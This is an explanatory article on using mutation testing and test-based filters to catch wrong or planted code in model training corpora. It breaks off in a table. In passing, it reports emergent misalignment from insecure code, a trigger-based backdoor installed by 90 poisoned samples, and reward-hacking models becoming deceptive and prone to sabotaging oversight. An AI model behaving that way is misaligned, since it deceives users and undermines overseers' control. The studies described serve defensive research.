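# Can mutation testing find subtly wrong code in a model's training data?

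## How mutation testing works and what it measures

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault into each and runs the tests on every copy. Tests that fail on nearly all the faulty copies check the program closely, while tests that keep passing would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. Researchers have since applied it to languages including Fortran, Java and SQL.

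Language models learn to write code from huge collections of existing code. Some of that code is wrong, meaning that it runs, or at least looks plausible, but does not do what its task or specification asks. Much of the wrong code contains ordinary bugs, which a person or a model made by mistake. Some may contain planted bugs, which someone added on purpose and tried to hide. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, lists incorrect code among the defects of training data, alongside outdated code, redundancy and noisy text. An obvious remedy is a test-based filter, which keeps code that passes its tests and drops code that fails. Such a filter can be no better than its tests, so a method for grading tests looks useful here.

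### One function and six mutants

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns True if a person is 18 or older. A correct solution in Python has one working line:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
```

A mutation tool alters a program by fixed rules, called mutation operators, to produce changed versions called mutants. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter from a software-testing textbook, lists operators for the language C that replace one comparison with another, swap constants and variables, delete statements, or wrap a value in an absolute-value function. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Google that supports only five operators and had produced almost 15 million mutants.

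Each altered copy is a mutant. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. Swapping `>=` for each of the other five comparisons gives five mutants of the age function, and wrapping `age` in an absolute value gives a sixth. Here is what happens when three tests run on them:

| Mutant | Age 10, expects False | Age 30, expects True | Age 18, expects True |
|---|---|---|---|
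| `age > 18` | passes | passes | fails |
| `age < 18` | fails | fails | fails |
| `age <= 18` | fails | fails | passes |
| `age == 18` | passes | fails | passes |
| `age != 18` | fails | passes | fails |
| `abs(age) >= 18` | passes | passes | passes |

With only the tests at 10 and 30, the mutant `age > 18` survives because it differs from the original only at 18. Both tests run the function's only line, so code coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) is 100%, but coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check the result. To kill a mutant, a test has to run the altered code, give it an input for which the change matters, and check an output that the difference affects, as a test at 18 does.

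No test can kill the mutant `abs(age) >= 18`, because ages are never negative and it therefore returns the same answer as the original for every valid input. Such a mutant is called equivalent. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent. The tests at 10 and 30 kill four out of five, a score of 80%, and adding the test at 18 raises the score to 100%. Someone who failed to notice the equivalent mutant would compute the score for the first two tests as four out of six, or 67%.

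It is hard to tell whether a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give a short proof that no automatic method can always do it. Suppose a method could generate, for any program, inputs on which every nearby program that behaves differently gives a different answer. Anyone could then decide whether two neighbouring programs are equivalent by running both on those inputs. For most programming languages, no procedure can decide this in general, so no such generator can exist. In practice, people inspect the survivors. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, used a language model to write mutants for JavaScript packages, examined a sample of the survivors by hand, and found that about 20% were equivalent. Without such an inspection, the score a tool reports tends to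 be too low, because it counts equivalent mutants as ones the tests missed.

### Why small faults might be enough

A program can be wrong in countless ways, but a mutation tool makes only tiny changes. The case for this approach depends on two hypotheses from the method's founding paper, *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a few small edits would correct a real fault. The coupling effect is the claim that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

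Budd and colleagues turned the first of these into an argument by elimination. Let *f* be the function that the program ought to compute, *P* the program someone wrote, and *D* a set of test inputs. Assume that either *P* or some program close to *P* computes *f*. Now suppose that two conditions hold:

1. *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x* in *D*.
2. Every program *Q* close to *P* either behaves exactly like *P* or gives a different answer from *P* on some *x* in *D*.

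Any *Q* in the neighbourhood that behaves differently from *P* then disagrees with *P* on some input in *D*. *P* agrees with *f* on that input, so *Q* must be wrong there. This rules out every such *Q*, so *P* is correct. The coupling effect makes the work manageable because a tester only has to check condition 2 on the simplest neighbours, the mutants.

The evidence for the two hypotheses is uneven. Jia and Harman report experiments by the software researcher Jeff Offutt on a few small programs, in which tests that killed all single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. Whether tests that kill mutants also catch real faults matters more, and Petrović and colleagues found such coupling for past high-priority faults at Google. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), the existing evidence for that hypothesis is inconclusive.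 The usual mutation operators also do not produce some real faults. Tip and colleagues give the example of calling the wrong method on an object.

Neither hypothesis accounts for an adversary. Budd and colleagues explicitly exclude "pathological" programs, defining a non-pathological program as one written by a competent programmer who understood the task. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that errors are mistakes in transcribing the programmer's mental model into code. Someone who plants a bug makes no such mistake, because the faulty program is the one they intended to write.

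A planted bug can still be small. An attacker could reasonably change `>=` to `>`, the same edit a mutation tool would make, but can also choose a small edit that the tests miss. The usual defence of the coupling effect is also weaker for planted bugs. According to *Fault-Based Testing*, a complex fault amounts to several small changes, and a test that detects one of them will detect the whole fault unless the other changes mask it. An attacker can arrange this masking, which happens only by chance in honest mistakes.

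### When the program is already wrong

Suppose now that the corpus contains this version, for the same task:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age > 18
```

Before a tool makes any mutants, it runs the tests on the original program, and they have to pass. Jia and Harman say that if the program turns out to be incorrect, someone has to fix it before mutation begins. That is reasonable advice for a developer who knows what the program is for, but in a training corpus the mistake may go unnoticed. The tests at 10 and 30 pass, so the tool uses the wrong version as the reference for every mutant.

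The tool then mutates `age > 18`, and one of the mutants is `age >= 18`, the correct program. This mutant survives, and the mutation score is 80%, as before. A person or model trying to raise the score adds a test at 18. If the expected answer comes from running the code, the new test asserts False. It passes on the wrong version and kills the correct one, which raises the score to 100%. Anyone who later corrects the function will see the suite fail.

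An independent test oracle is missing. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as an assertion in a test, a trusted solution to the same task, or a person who has read the specification. In the argument by elimination, condition 1 depends on the oracle because it compares *P* with *f*. When the expected answers come from *P* itself, that condition becomes *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*), which is true of every program. The mutation score measures condition 2, which does not involve *f*. A high score means that the tests tightly constrain the program's present behaviour, but it is evidence that the code is correct only when the expected answers come from somewhere other than the code.

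Even experts can miss a fault when they compare a mutant only with the original program. *Fault-Based Testing* uses as its example a small program for converting line endings, which one of its authors ran regularly and believed to be correct. A test with mixed line endings should have killed a certain mutant but did not, because the mutant and the original failed in the same way and comparing them showed no difference. Checking either output against the expected one would have exposed the fault.

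Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied tests written by language models. They found mutation scores informative for comparing models when the code could be assumed free of bugs. They did not compute scores for code that was already buggy, because the requirement that every test first pass on the unmutated code would exclude the tests that expose the bug.

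How often do models write tests that protect a mistake? Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected faults into 145 past changes to three scientific and data-analysis projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, had a model write tests from the faulty code, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. There are four possible outcomes:

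| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reveals the fault |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault |
| passes | passes | cannot tell the versions apart |
| fails | fails | is itself invalid |

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The share that revealed it would be lower in ordinary practice, because test generators usually discard tests that fail on the code being tested. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them.

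Real bugs produce the same pattern at lower rates. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen gave 11 language models current in 2025 the buggy and repaired versions of 318 Java methods. One method should treat two texts as equal whenever their characters match, but the buggy version returned false if Java stored them as different types of object. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring false. Across all models, 3.84% of tests written from buggy code enforced the bug, compared with 0.46% of those written from repaired code. The share that would catch the bug was 2.98% with buggy code and 8.51% with repaired code. Better models may not fix this by themselves, because the models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests from buggy code.

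Hiding the code from the models while they write tests helps somewhat. When the models first described what each method was meant to do and then wrote tests from the description alone, the bug-enforcing share fell to 2.69% and the bug-catching share rose to 4.50%. The description still came from buggy code, so it could repeat part of the mistake. Using the original task text avoids that problem, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a person still needs to check the expected outputs a model derives from a written specification. A trusted solution can fail too, because any defect in it would make correct programs look wrong.

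### What a code corpus holds

Whether an independent oracle exists depends largely on the kind of data. Most code corpora consist mainly of raw files from public repositories. The best-known public collection is The Stack. Its second version contains about 900 billion tokens (word fragments) in more than 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the files come from the Software Heritage archive, with discussions of issues, proposed changes, notebooks and documentation added.

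Many repositories include tests, but a corpus often loses the link between a file and its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes raw code that its developers collected and deduplicated file by file. Other developers keep each repository's files together. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) places each file near the files it imports and drops any repository in which fewer than 20% of the code files import another. Keeping the files together preserves the context that tests need, though only some repositories will build and run.

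Commits and pull requests are another large source. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one or more changes. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, chosen by stars, copies, number of commits and how long they had been maintained. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used 4 million pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred repositories and 6 million more from Python projects. Popularity and maintenance are at best indirect signs that code works.

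Commits can still contain good oracles. A developer who fixes a bug often adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and this test records a human judgement about what the program should do. A model learning to repair programs also needs to see the faulty code from before the fix, so a filter that deleted every faulty version would remove the examples it needs.

Solutions to programming contests are the easiest material to check. Each problem has a written statement, and the organisers prepare inputs and expected outputs independently of the contestants' programs. The tests may cover too few cases, but a contestant's mistakes do not carry over into them. Each benchmark task in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) similarly has a description, a reference solution and a test suite.

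Model-written exercises vary most. The synthetic data in *Mellum2 Technical Report* includes question answering, code rewriting, translation between languages and generated tests. An exercise normally has a task description, but it has tests only if its makers asked for them. If the same model wrote the solution and then the tests, one misreading of the task can put the same error into both, and the wrong solution will pass.

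### Counting a filter's mistakes

A test-based filter can fail in two ways: by keeping wrong code and by rejecting correct code. Take an invented corpus of 10,000 programs, of which 500 are wrong:

| | Filter rejects | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct code | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The base rate here is the share of programs in the corpus that are wrong before filtering (500 in 10,000, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of wrong programs that the filter keeps (100 in 500, or 20%), and recall is the share of wrong programs that it rejects (400 in 500, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects (950 in 9,500, or 10%). Precision is the share of rejected programs that are wrong (400 in 1,350, or about 30%). After filtering, 100 of the remaining 8,650 programs are wrong, or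 1.2%.

A mutation score is the share of mutants, made by a tool from one program, that a test suite detects. The miss rate is the share of wrong programs written by people and models that the suite accepts. Those programs may fail in ways no mutant imitates, so a mutation score of 80% does not imply a miss rate of 20%. The miss rate also depends on the oracle. The suite that expects False at age 18 has a perfect mutation score on the wrong function. Used as a filter, it keeps that function and rejects the correct one, so a single bad assertion causes both a miss and a false alarm.

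Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and this matters most for planted bugs, which may be very rare. Suppose 100 programs in a million contain one, and a filter has the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate as before. The filter catches 80 of them but also rejects 99,990 programs without a planted bug, so fewer than one in a thousand of the programs it rejects contains one.

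## What wrong code does to a model, and what removing it does

How much wrong code a filter can acceptably miss depends on what that code does to a model trained on it. Researchers have measured two kinds of harm. The model can reproduce particular bugs, and its behavior can also change in conversations unrelated to code. But experiments that removed wrong code from training data found smaller benefits than one might expect.

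### Copying known bugs

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat mistakes that programmers have already fixed. They started from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, and kept the 546 bugs whose fixes changed existing lines. For each bug, they gave a model all the code before the faulty line and asked it to continue. They then compared the first line the model wrote with both the buggy line and the corrected one. In one case, a programmer had set `iterator2` from the object `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 wrote the same wrong line.

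A single line can't run by itself, so the comparison used only the text. A completion counted as buggy if it matched the buggy line or was more similar to it than to the fix, and as correct if it matched the fix or was more similar to that. Completions that resembled neither line were counted separately and made up 26% to 61% of the total, depending on the model.

| Model | Identical to the fix | Identical to the bug | Identical copies as a share of all buggy completions |
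|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 23.5% |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 17.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 15.0% |

Guo and colleagues say that on average 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. Their counts give a lower figure of 39.8% (415 of 1,043 buggy completions), and averaging the seven models' rates gives 36.7%. Exact copies are common on any of these figures, but the completions counted as buggy include lines that merely look more like the bug than the fix, and some of those may work.

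Guo and colleagues attribute these copies to memorised training data, which they did not examine. A model could also make the programmer's mistake independently, because it is easy to write `p1` twice by accident. The GPT-4o results do suggest memorisation, because the model exactly reproduced either the bug or the fix for 55% of the buggy lines, but only 34% of comparable ordinary lines from the same projects. Defects4J is a widely used benchmark, so its bugs may be unusually common in training data. If so, the GPT-4o figure overstates how often a model would copy an obscure bug.

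Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 Java bugs, each fixed by changing one statement, and searched for the buggy and fixed versions in The Stack v2, the training data for the StarCoder2 models. An exact search of 68 terabytes would be slow, so they used a compressed index of 50-character sequences, which wrongly reports a match about 0.1% of the time. They then computed the probability a model assigned to each version, given the code before it. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B gave the fix the higher score, under two ways of scoring a line.

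| Version found in The Stack v2 | Number of pairs | Fix favoured, by average token probability | Fix favoured, by least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 2,169 | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 44% | 78% |

When lines are scored by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, the model favours whichever version, buggy or fixed, was the only one in the corpus. Scoring each line by its least probable token removes this effect, and the model favours the fix in every group. So the probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether the model has learned the bug.

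More worryingly, when Al-Kaswan and colleagues sampled five completions for each pair and counted exact matches, buggy lines outnumbered fixed ones in all four groups, most heavily where the corpus contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the corpus raised the number of correct completions modestly for StarCoder2 and hardly at all for SmolLM3, a smaller open model. Removing a bug from a corpus should therefore reduce copying, but it won't stop models from writing the bug, since they also wrote bugs that the index did not find.

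This evidence is observational. The bugs found without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,169 for the whole set. Longer-lived bugs may look more natural to both programmers and models, which could explain some of the apparent effect of exposure.

The effect of exposure also depends on the type of bug. The models favoured the fix regardless of what the corpus contained when the bug was a wrong operator, but favoured whichever version was in the corpus when it was a wrong number. For wrong numbers, Mellum-4B, an open code model, favoured the fix in 87 cases and the bug in 31 when the corpus contained only the fix, but favoured the fix in 56 and the bug in 102 when it contained only the bug. Common mutation tools change both operators and constants. These results suggest that, for stopping models from copying bugs, it matters more whether the tests kill the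 mutants with changed constants.

Some snippets occur dozens or hundreds of times in The Stack v2, because people copy files and whole repositories. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an analysis by Jahanshahi and Mockus, who found that 17% of the dataset's files are copies that have a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions fix a bug. That would mean about 3% of the files contain a bug that somebody has already fixed elsewhere.

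### Effects beyond code

Training a model on bad code can also affect its answers when nobody has asked for code. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

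Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code as before, but the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned on the original evaluation. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code causes broad misalignment when the only plausible explanation for the code is that the assistant means harm.

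The harmful set and the teaching set contain identical programs, so a filter that checks only the code can't distinguish them. A test-based filter might well keep both, because a program can return every expected answer and still have a security hole. Tests catch such code only if they include security requirements.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied the share of insecure code in a training set of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code was insecure. For subtly incorrect health advice, 25% was enough. They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, was already more active when 5% of the code was insecure,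 although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a small share of insecure code can also change a model's behaviour in a way the usual evaluation misses. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the fine-tuned models questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Even 5% insecure code led to some misaligned answers under this instruction.

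The teaching control produced more misalignment than it first appeared to. When a question resembled the training requests because it mentioned preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code, which is closer to what a filtered code corpus would look like, while Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with chat. A model may easily learn separate behaviors for code and conversation, so diluting with chat could make hidden effects more likely. The internal signal at 5% gives some reason to expect them when the filler is secure code too, but Wang and colleagues did not test those models with prompts that resembled code.

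Misalignment generally seems to be worse on questions that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to nearer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote datasets to present the same content in different forms, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Their test questions were general, though, and probably understate the risk for a coding assistant, because its users mostly send prompts about code, which lie nearer to insecure training examples.

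Later training removes much of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation and still found misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for a Python string, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

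None of this shows that ordinary bugs cause emergent misalignment. The insecure answers all had the same kind of flaw, hidden from a user who had asked for working code, whereas bugs in public repositories are varied and mostly unintentional. The more immediate risk from automatically generated code may be programs that game their tests, which a test-based filter keeps because they pass. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

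### What happened when researchers removed wrong code

The most direct test is in *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the reasoning and programs that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced for programming-contest problems. They had tests for 445,618 of these solutions. They trained one copy of the smaller model on all of them, one on the 151,251 that passed, and one on an equal number that failed. The scores are the percentages of problems each copy solved at the first attempt in two sets of contest problems.

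| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Filtering for correctness made the model worse, and the solutions the filter would have removed were better training data than those it kept. Two other things changed along with correctness, so these results don't show that wrong code is good for models.

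One is size, because the unfiltered set is almost three times as large as the correct one. Elsewhere in the same work, scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 25,000 to 736,000 solutions. The comparison did not include a model trained on a random third of the unfiltered solutions, which would have shown how much of the 7.1-point loss on LiveCodeBench came from having less data.

The correct and incorrect sets were the same size, so size cannot explain why training on the incorrect solutions gave higher scores, but the difficulty of the problems could. DeepSeek-R1 solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so choosing its correct solutions also selects easier problems. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, and that adding varied, difficult problems improved scores more than anything else they tried. A long attempt at a hard problem can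 contain much useful reasoning even when the final program fails. To isolate the effect of correctness, one would take problems for which DeepSeek-R1 had produced both a passing and a failing solution, then train one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones.

The gap between correct and incorrect solutions is also much smaller on CodeContests (0.19 points) than on LiveCodeBench (5.3 points). The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that dropping every failed solution can do more harm than good if it also removes the hard problems. The published dataset therefore keeps the incorrect solutions.

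Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) compared training sets of the same size in *OpenCodeInstruct*. They used four different methods to select 500,000 exercises each from five million model-written ones, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each selection. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks, and a plus sign marks a version with more thorough tests.

| How they chose the 500,000 | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
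|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed every test | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Passed every test | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
| Top score from a model judge | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

With size held constant, models trained on passing code scored higher than those trained on failing code. But passing code beat random selection by only 0.2 points, which is less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems. Training on code that failed every test lowered scores by at most 2.9 points compared with random selection, which seems little for a training set made up entirely of apparent failures.

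The likely reason is that many of those failures did not come from wrong code. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote both the solutions and their tests, and *OpenCodeInstruct* attributes many of the complete failures to incorrect tests or to code that could not practically be run, for example because it timed out. The same model also judged the solutions, yet its selection improved all four scores by 1.3 to 2.7 points over random selection. Its top-rated solutions passed only 77% of their tests on average, so the judge kept many programs that a strict test-based filter would have dropped. This comparison covers only one judge and one set of weak tests, and better tests might reverse the ranking. The section on error rates discusses how often tests reject correct code.

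A smaller experiment used better tests and found a clearer, though still modest, benefit from filtering. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write five different solutions to each problem, then trained it on those solutions. They compared training on all the solutions with training only on those that passed the benchmark's tests, and evaluated both versions on held-out problems.

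| Benchmark | Solutions kept by the filter | Change at one attempt | Change at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the last column shows how often at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. The filter improved first-attempt results on all three benchmarks, even though it discarded up to 72% of the data without replacing it. A smaller training set would normally put the filtered model at a disadvantage, so the result is a little more impressive than the size of the gains alone would imply. But each version was trained only once, so luck could account for part of a gain this small.

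Two differences could explain why filtering helped here but hurt in *OpenCodeReasoning*, and the experiments don't separate them. Each problem here had five attempts, so a filter could often drop the bad ones and still keep the problem. The tasks here were also short, and their solutions did not come with long reasoning that might be worth learning from even when the program fails.

These were all fine-tuning experiments, in which the model already knew how to program. A corpus filter would mostly be applied to pretraining data, the much larger body of text from which a model first learns. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two code filters in a controlled pretraining experiment on 500 billion tokens. Replacing fixed rules with quality scores from a language model raised the average coding score by 1.16 points, nearly all of it from a 3.4-point gain on MBPP. But the scoring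 targeted configuration files, long lists of constants, automatically generated code and files with little logic, rather than wrong code, so the result provides little evidence about what removing bugs from pretraining data would do.

### Correcting instead of deleting

All these filters delete what they reject. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deletion with repair, using bad medical advice instead of code. A model fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of the test questions. Epifano then either deleted a random portion of the bad medical answers from the training set or had another model replace them with correct answers to the same medical questions.

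| Share of the bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad answers reduced misalignment less than correcting a tenth of them, although the differences at 10% are too uncertain to rely on. Correction also dilutes the remaining bad answers more than deletion does, because it keeps the dataset the same size, but dilution can't fully explain correction's advantage. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with half its bad answers deleted processed about 4,600 bad examples during training, and the model with a quarter corrected processed about 5,100. The model with corrections was still less misaligned, at 19.5% against 26.3%.

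Some of the benefit comes from adding good data. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad answers with the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction.

The same pattern appeared with examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded. Deleting a quarter of the examples left the fine-tuned model's tendency to cheat unchanged, while replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21 points, from about 63 on a 100-point scale. Epifano also cites a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that for six of seven behaviours, deleting the documents that attribution methods had ranked as most responsible worked no better than deleting random ones.

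These experiments show that deleting half the bad data may achieve very little. They don't show that complete deletion would fail, because they left at least half of the bad examples untouched. Code has an advantage here because a correction often exists already. If a later commit fixes a bug, a filter can replace the buggy version with the fixed one.

### How strict a filter has to be

A lenient filter suits general noise, by which I mean the unrelated ordinary bugs, failed exercises and broken files in any large corpus. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, training only on failing exercises lowered scores by less than three points, so missing a third or even half of this material is probably tolerable. Removing correct programs by mistake is the greater danger, particularly if they are hard or unusual. At a minimum, the filter should beat random deletion of the same amount of data, with the mix of problems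 held constant. When a problem has several solutions, keeping the best one is safer than dropping the problem because most of them fail.

Repeated bug patterns need a stricter filter. Copies of a buggy file usually come with the same tests, or with none, so a filter will tend to catch all of them or miss all of them. If a corpus contains 200 copies, a filter with a 20% miss rate will tend to leave all 200 or none, rather than 40. The miss rate should therefore be calculated over distinct bugs, not files, and it should be low for the bugs with the most copies. A moderate false-alarm rate does little harm as long as one good version of each file survives. For many of these bugs, comparing old copies with newer versions of the same file would take less work than running tests, and would also supply the correction.

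A filter must be strictest when the training data contains a small number of targeted samples. Dubiński and colleagues describe a fine-tuning set that mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography. All 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction. A model trained on the set behaved normally until a prompt contained that instruction, and then it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The experiment did not involve code, but it shows that 3% of a fine-tuning set can be enough to install a hidden behaviour.

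The earlier example filter, with its 20% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate, would not be good enough. If it were applied to a fine-tuning set with 20% insecure code, the remaining set would still be about 5% insecure, the level at which Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers. Getting down to 1% would require a miss rate below 4%, and their experiments don't establish that 1% is safe. The miss rate also has to hold for the specific flaw an attacker chose, because a filter could catch nearly all ordinary bugs and still miss every sample with that flaw. A filter this strict will raise many false alarms for each real find, so the flagged code needs a second check before anyone deletes it. Telling planted bugs from ordinary ones is a separate problem with its own methods.

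## Getting a code corpus to run

A test-based filter can judge only code that runs. Contest solutions and short exercises are mostly single files that need little more than a compiler or interpreter. A file from a public repository usually depends on other files, on outside libraries and sometimes on a running database. Testing it means recovering the whole repository and giving it an executable environment, which is a container where it builds and its tests run. A container is an isolated set of programs and files that one can create, copy and delete. Language-model agents can now set up such environments by the hundred thousand, but many repositories still end up without a working one.

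### From a repository to a verdict

The agent starts by reading the repository's files and choosing a base image, a ready-made container with an operating system and a particular version of a programming language. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with a separate image for every Python version from 3.6 to 3.14. Choosing the wrong image caused 13% of the system's failed Java builds.

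The agent then installs the libraries that the code needs. A library's package name can differ from the name that the code imports. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a Python project that imports a module named `docx`. The project needs the package `python-docx`, but an older tool installed a different package named `docx`. Some requirements become apparent only after others are installed. For example, installing a library can reveal that a compiler is missing.

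The agent compiles the program if the language requires it, then looks for the command that runs the tests. RepoLaunch accepts a build when most of the tests pass, including those for the core functions, and gives up on any command that takes longer than 30 minutes.

Many tests also need a service that the repository doesn't contain. The tests of Flask-MQTT, a Python library for passing messages between devices, need a separate program called Mosquitto, which doesn't appear in any list of Python packages. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *RAT* that their agent discovered this requirement by reading the scripts the project's developers use to run the tests.

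Missing services cause many test failures. Pan and colleagues tried their system, Graph2Env, on 200 Python repositories that were harder than average to set up. In 81.0% of them, the test framework could load and list every test. But on average, only 59.3% of a repository's tests passed. In the environments Graph2Env built successfully, 56% of the failing tests raised an error that usually means a service such as a database isn't running, and 22% raised one that usually means a missing setting. A filter that treated every failed test as a sign of wrong code would therefore reject many correct programs (see the section on error rates).

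The next step is to turn the printed output into a list that shows whether each test passed, failed or did not run. Mutation testing has to start from passing tests, so a single result for the whole suite isn't enough. With a full list, one can set aside, say, three tests that need a database and keep the other two hundred. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) use fixed patterns to read the output of common test frameworks and have a model write parsers for the rest. To check a parser, they change an assertion so that a test must fail, then see whether the parser reports the failure. Without the model-written parsers, their final dataset would have been 16% smaller.

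Finally, someone has to rebuild the environment from scratch, because an agent may have fixed something by hand and left the fix out of the saved instructions. Graph2Env replays its instructions in a fresh container before accepting them. It produced final instructions for 182 of the 200 repositories, and only one of those builds failed. Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same model without this replay, produced instructions for 193, and 22 of those builds failed. Wang and colleagues go further by building each environment three times and running the tests on the correct solution three times, keeping only cases with identical results. This removes many flaky tests, which pass or fail depending on things like timing.

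### Where repositories drop out

RepoLaunch built about 78% of the repositories it attempted, but the rate varies by language, and a successful build does not guarantee a usable verdict. Li and colleagues used the system to turn pull requests into repair tasks. The table shows that process for two languages, with each percentage given as a share of the row above.

| Stage | C# | Rust |
|---|---|---|
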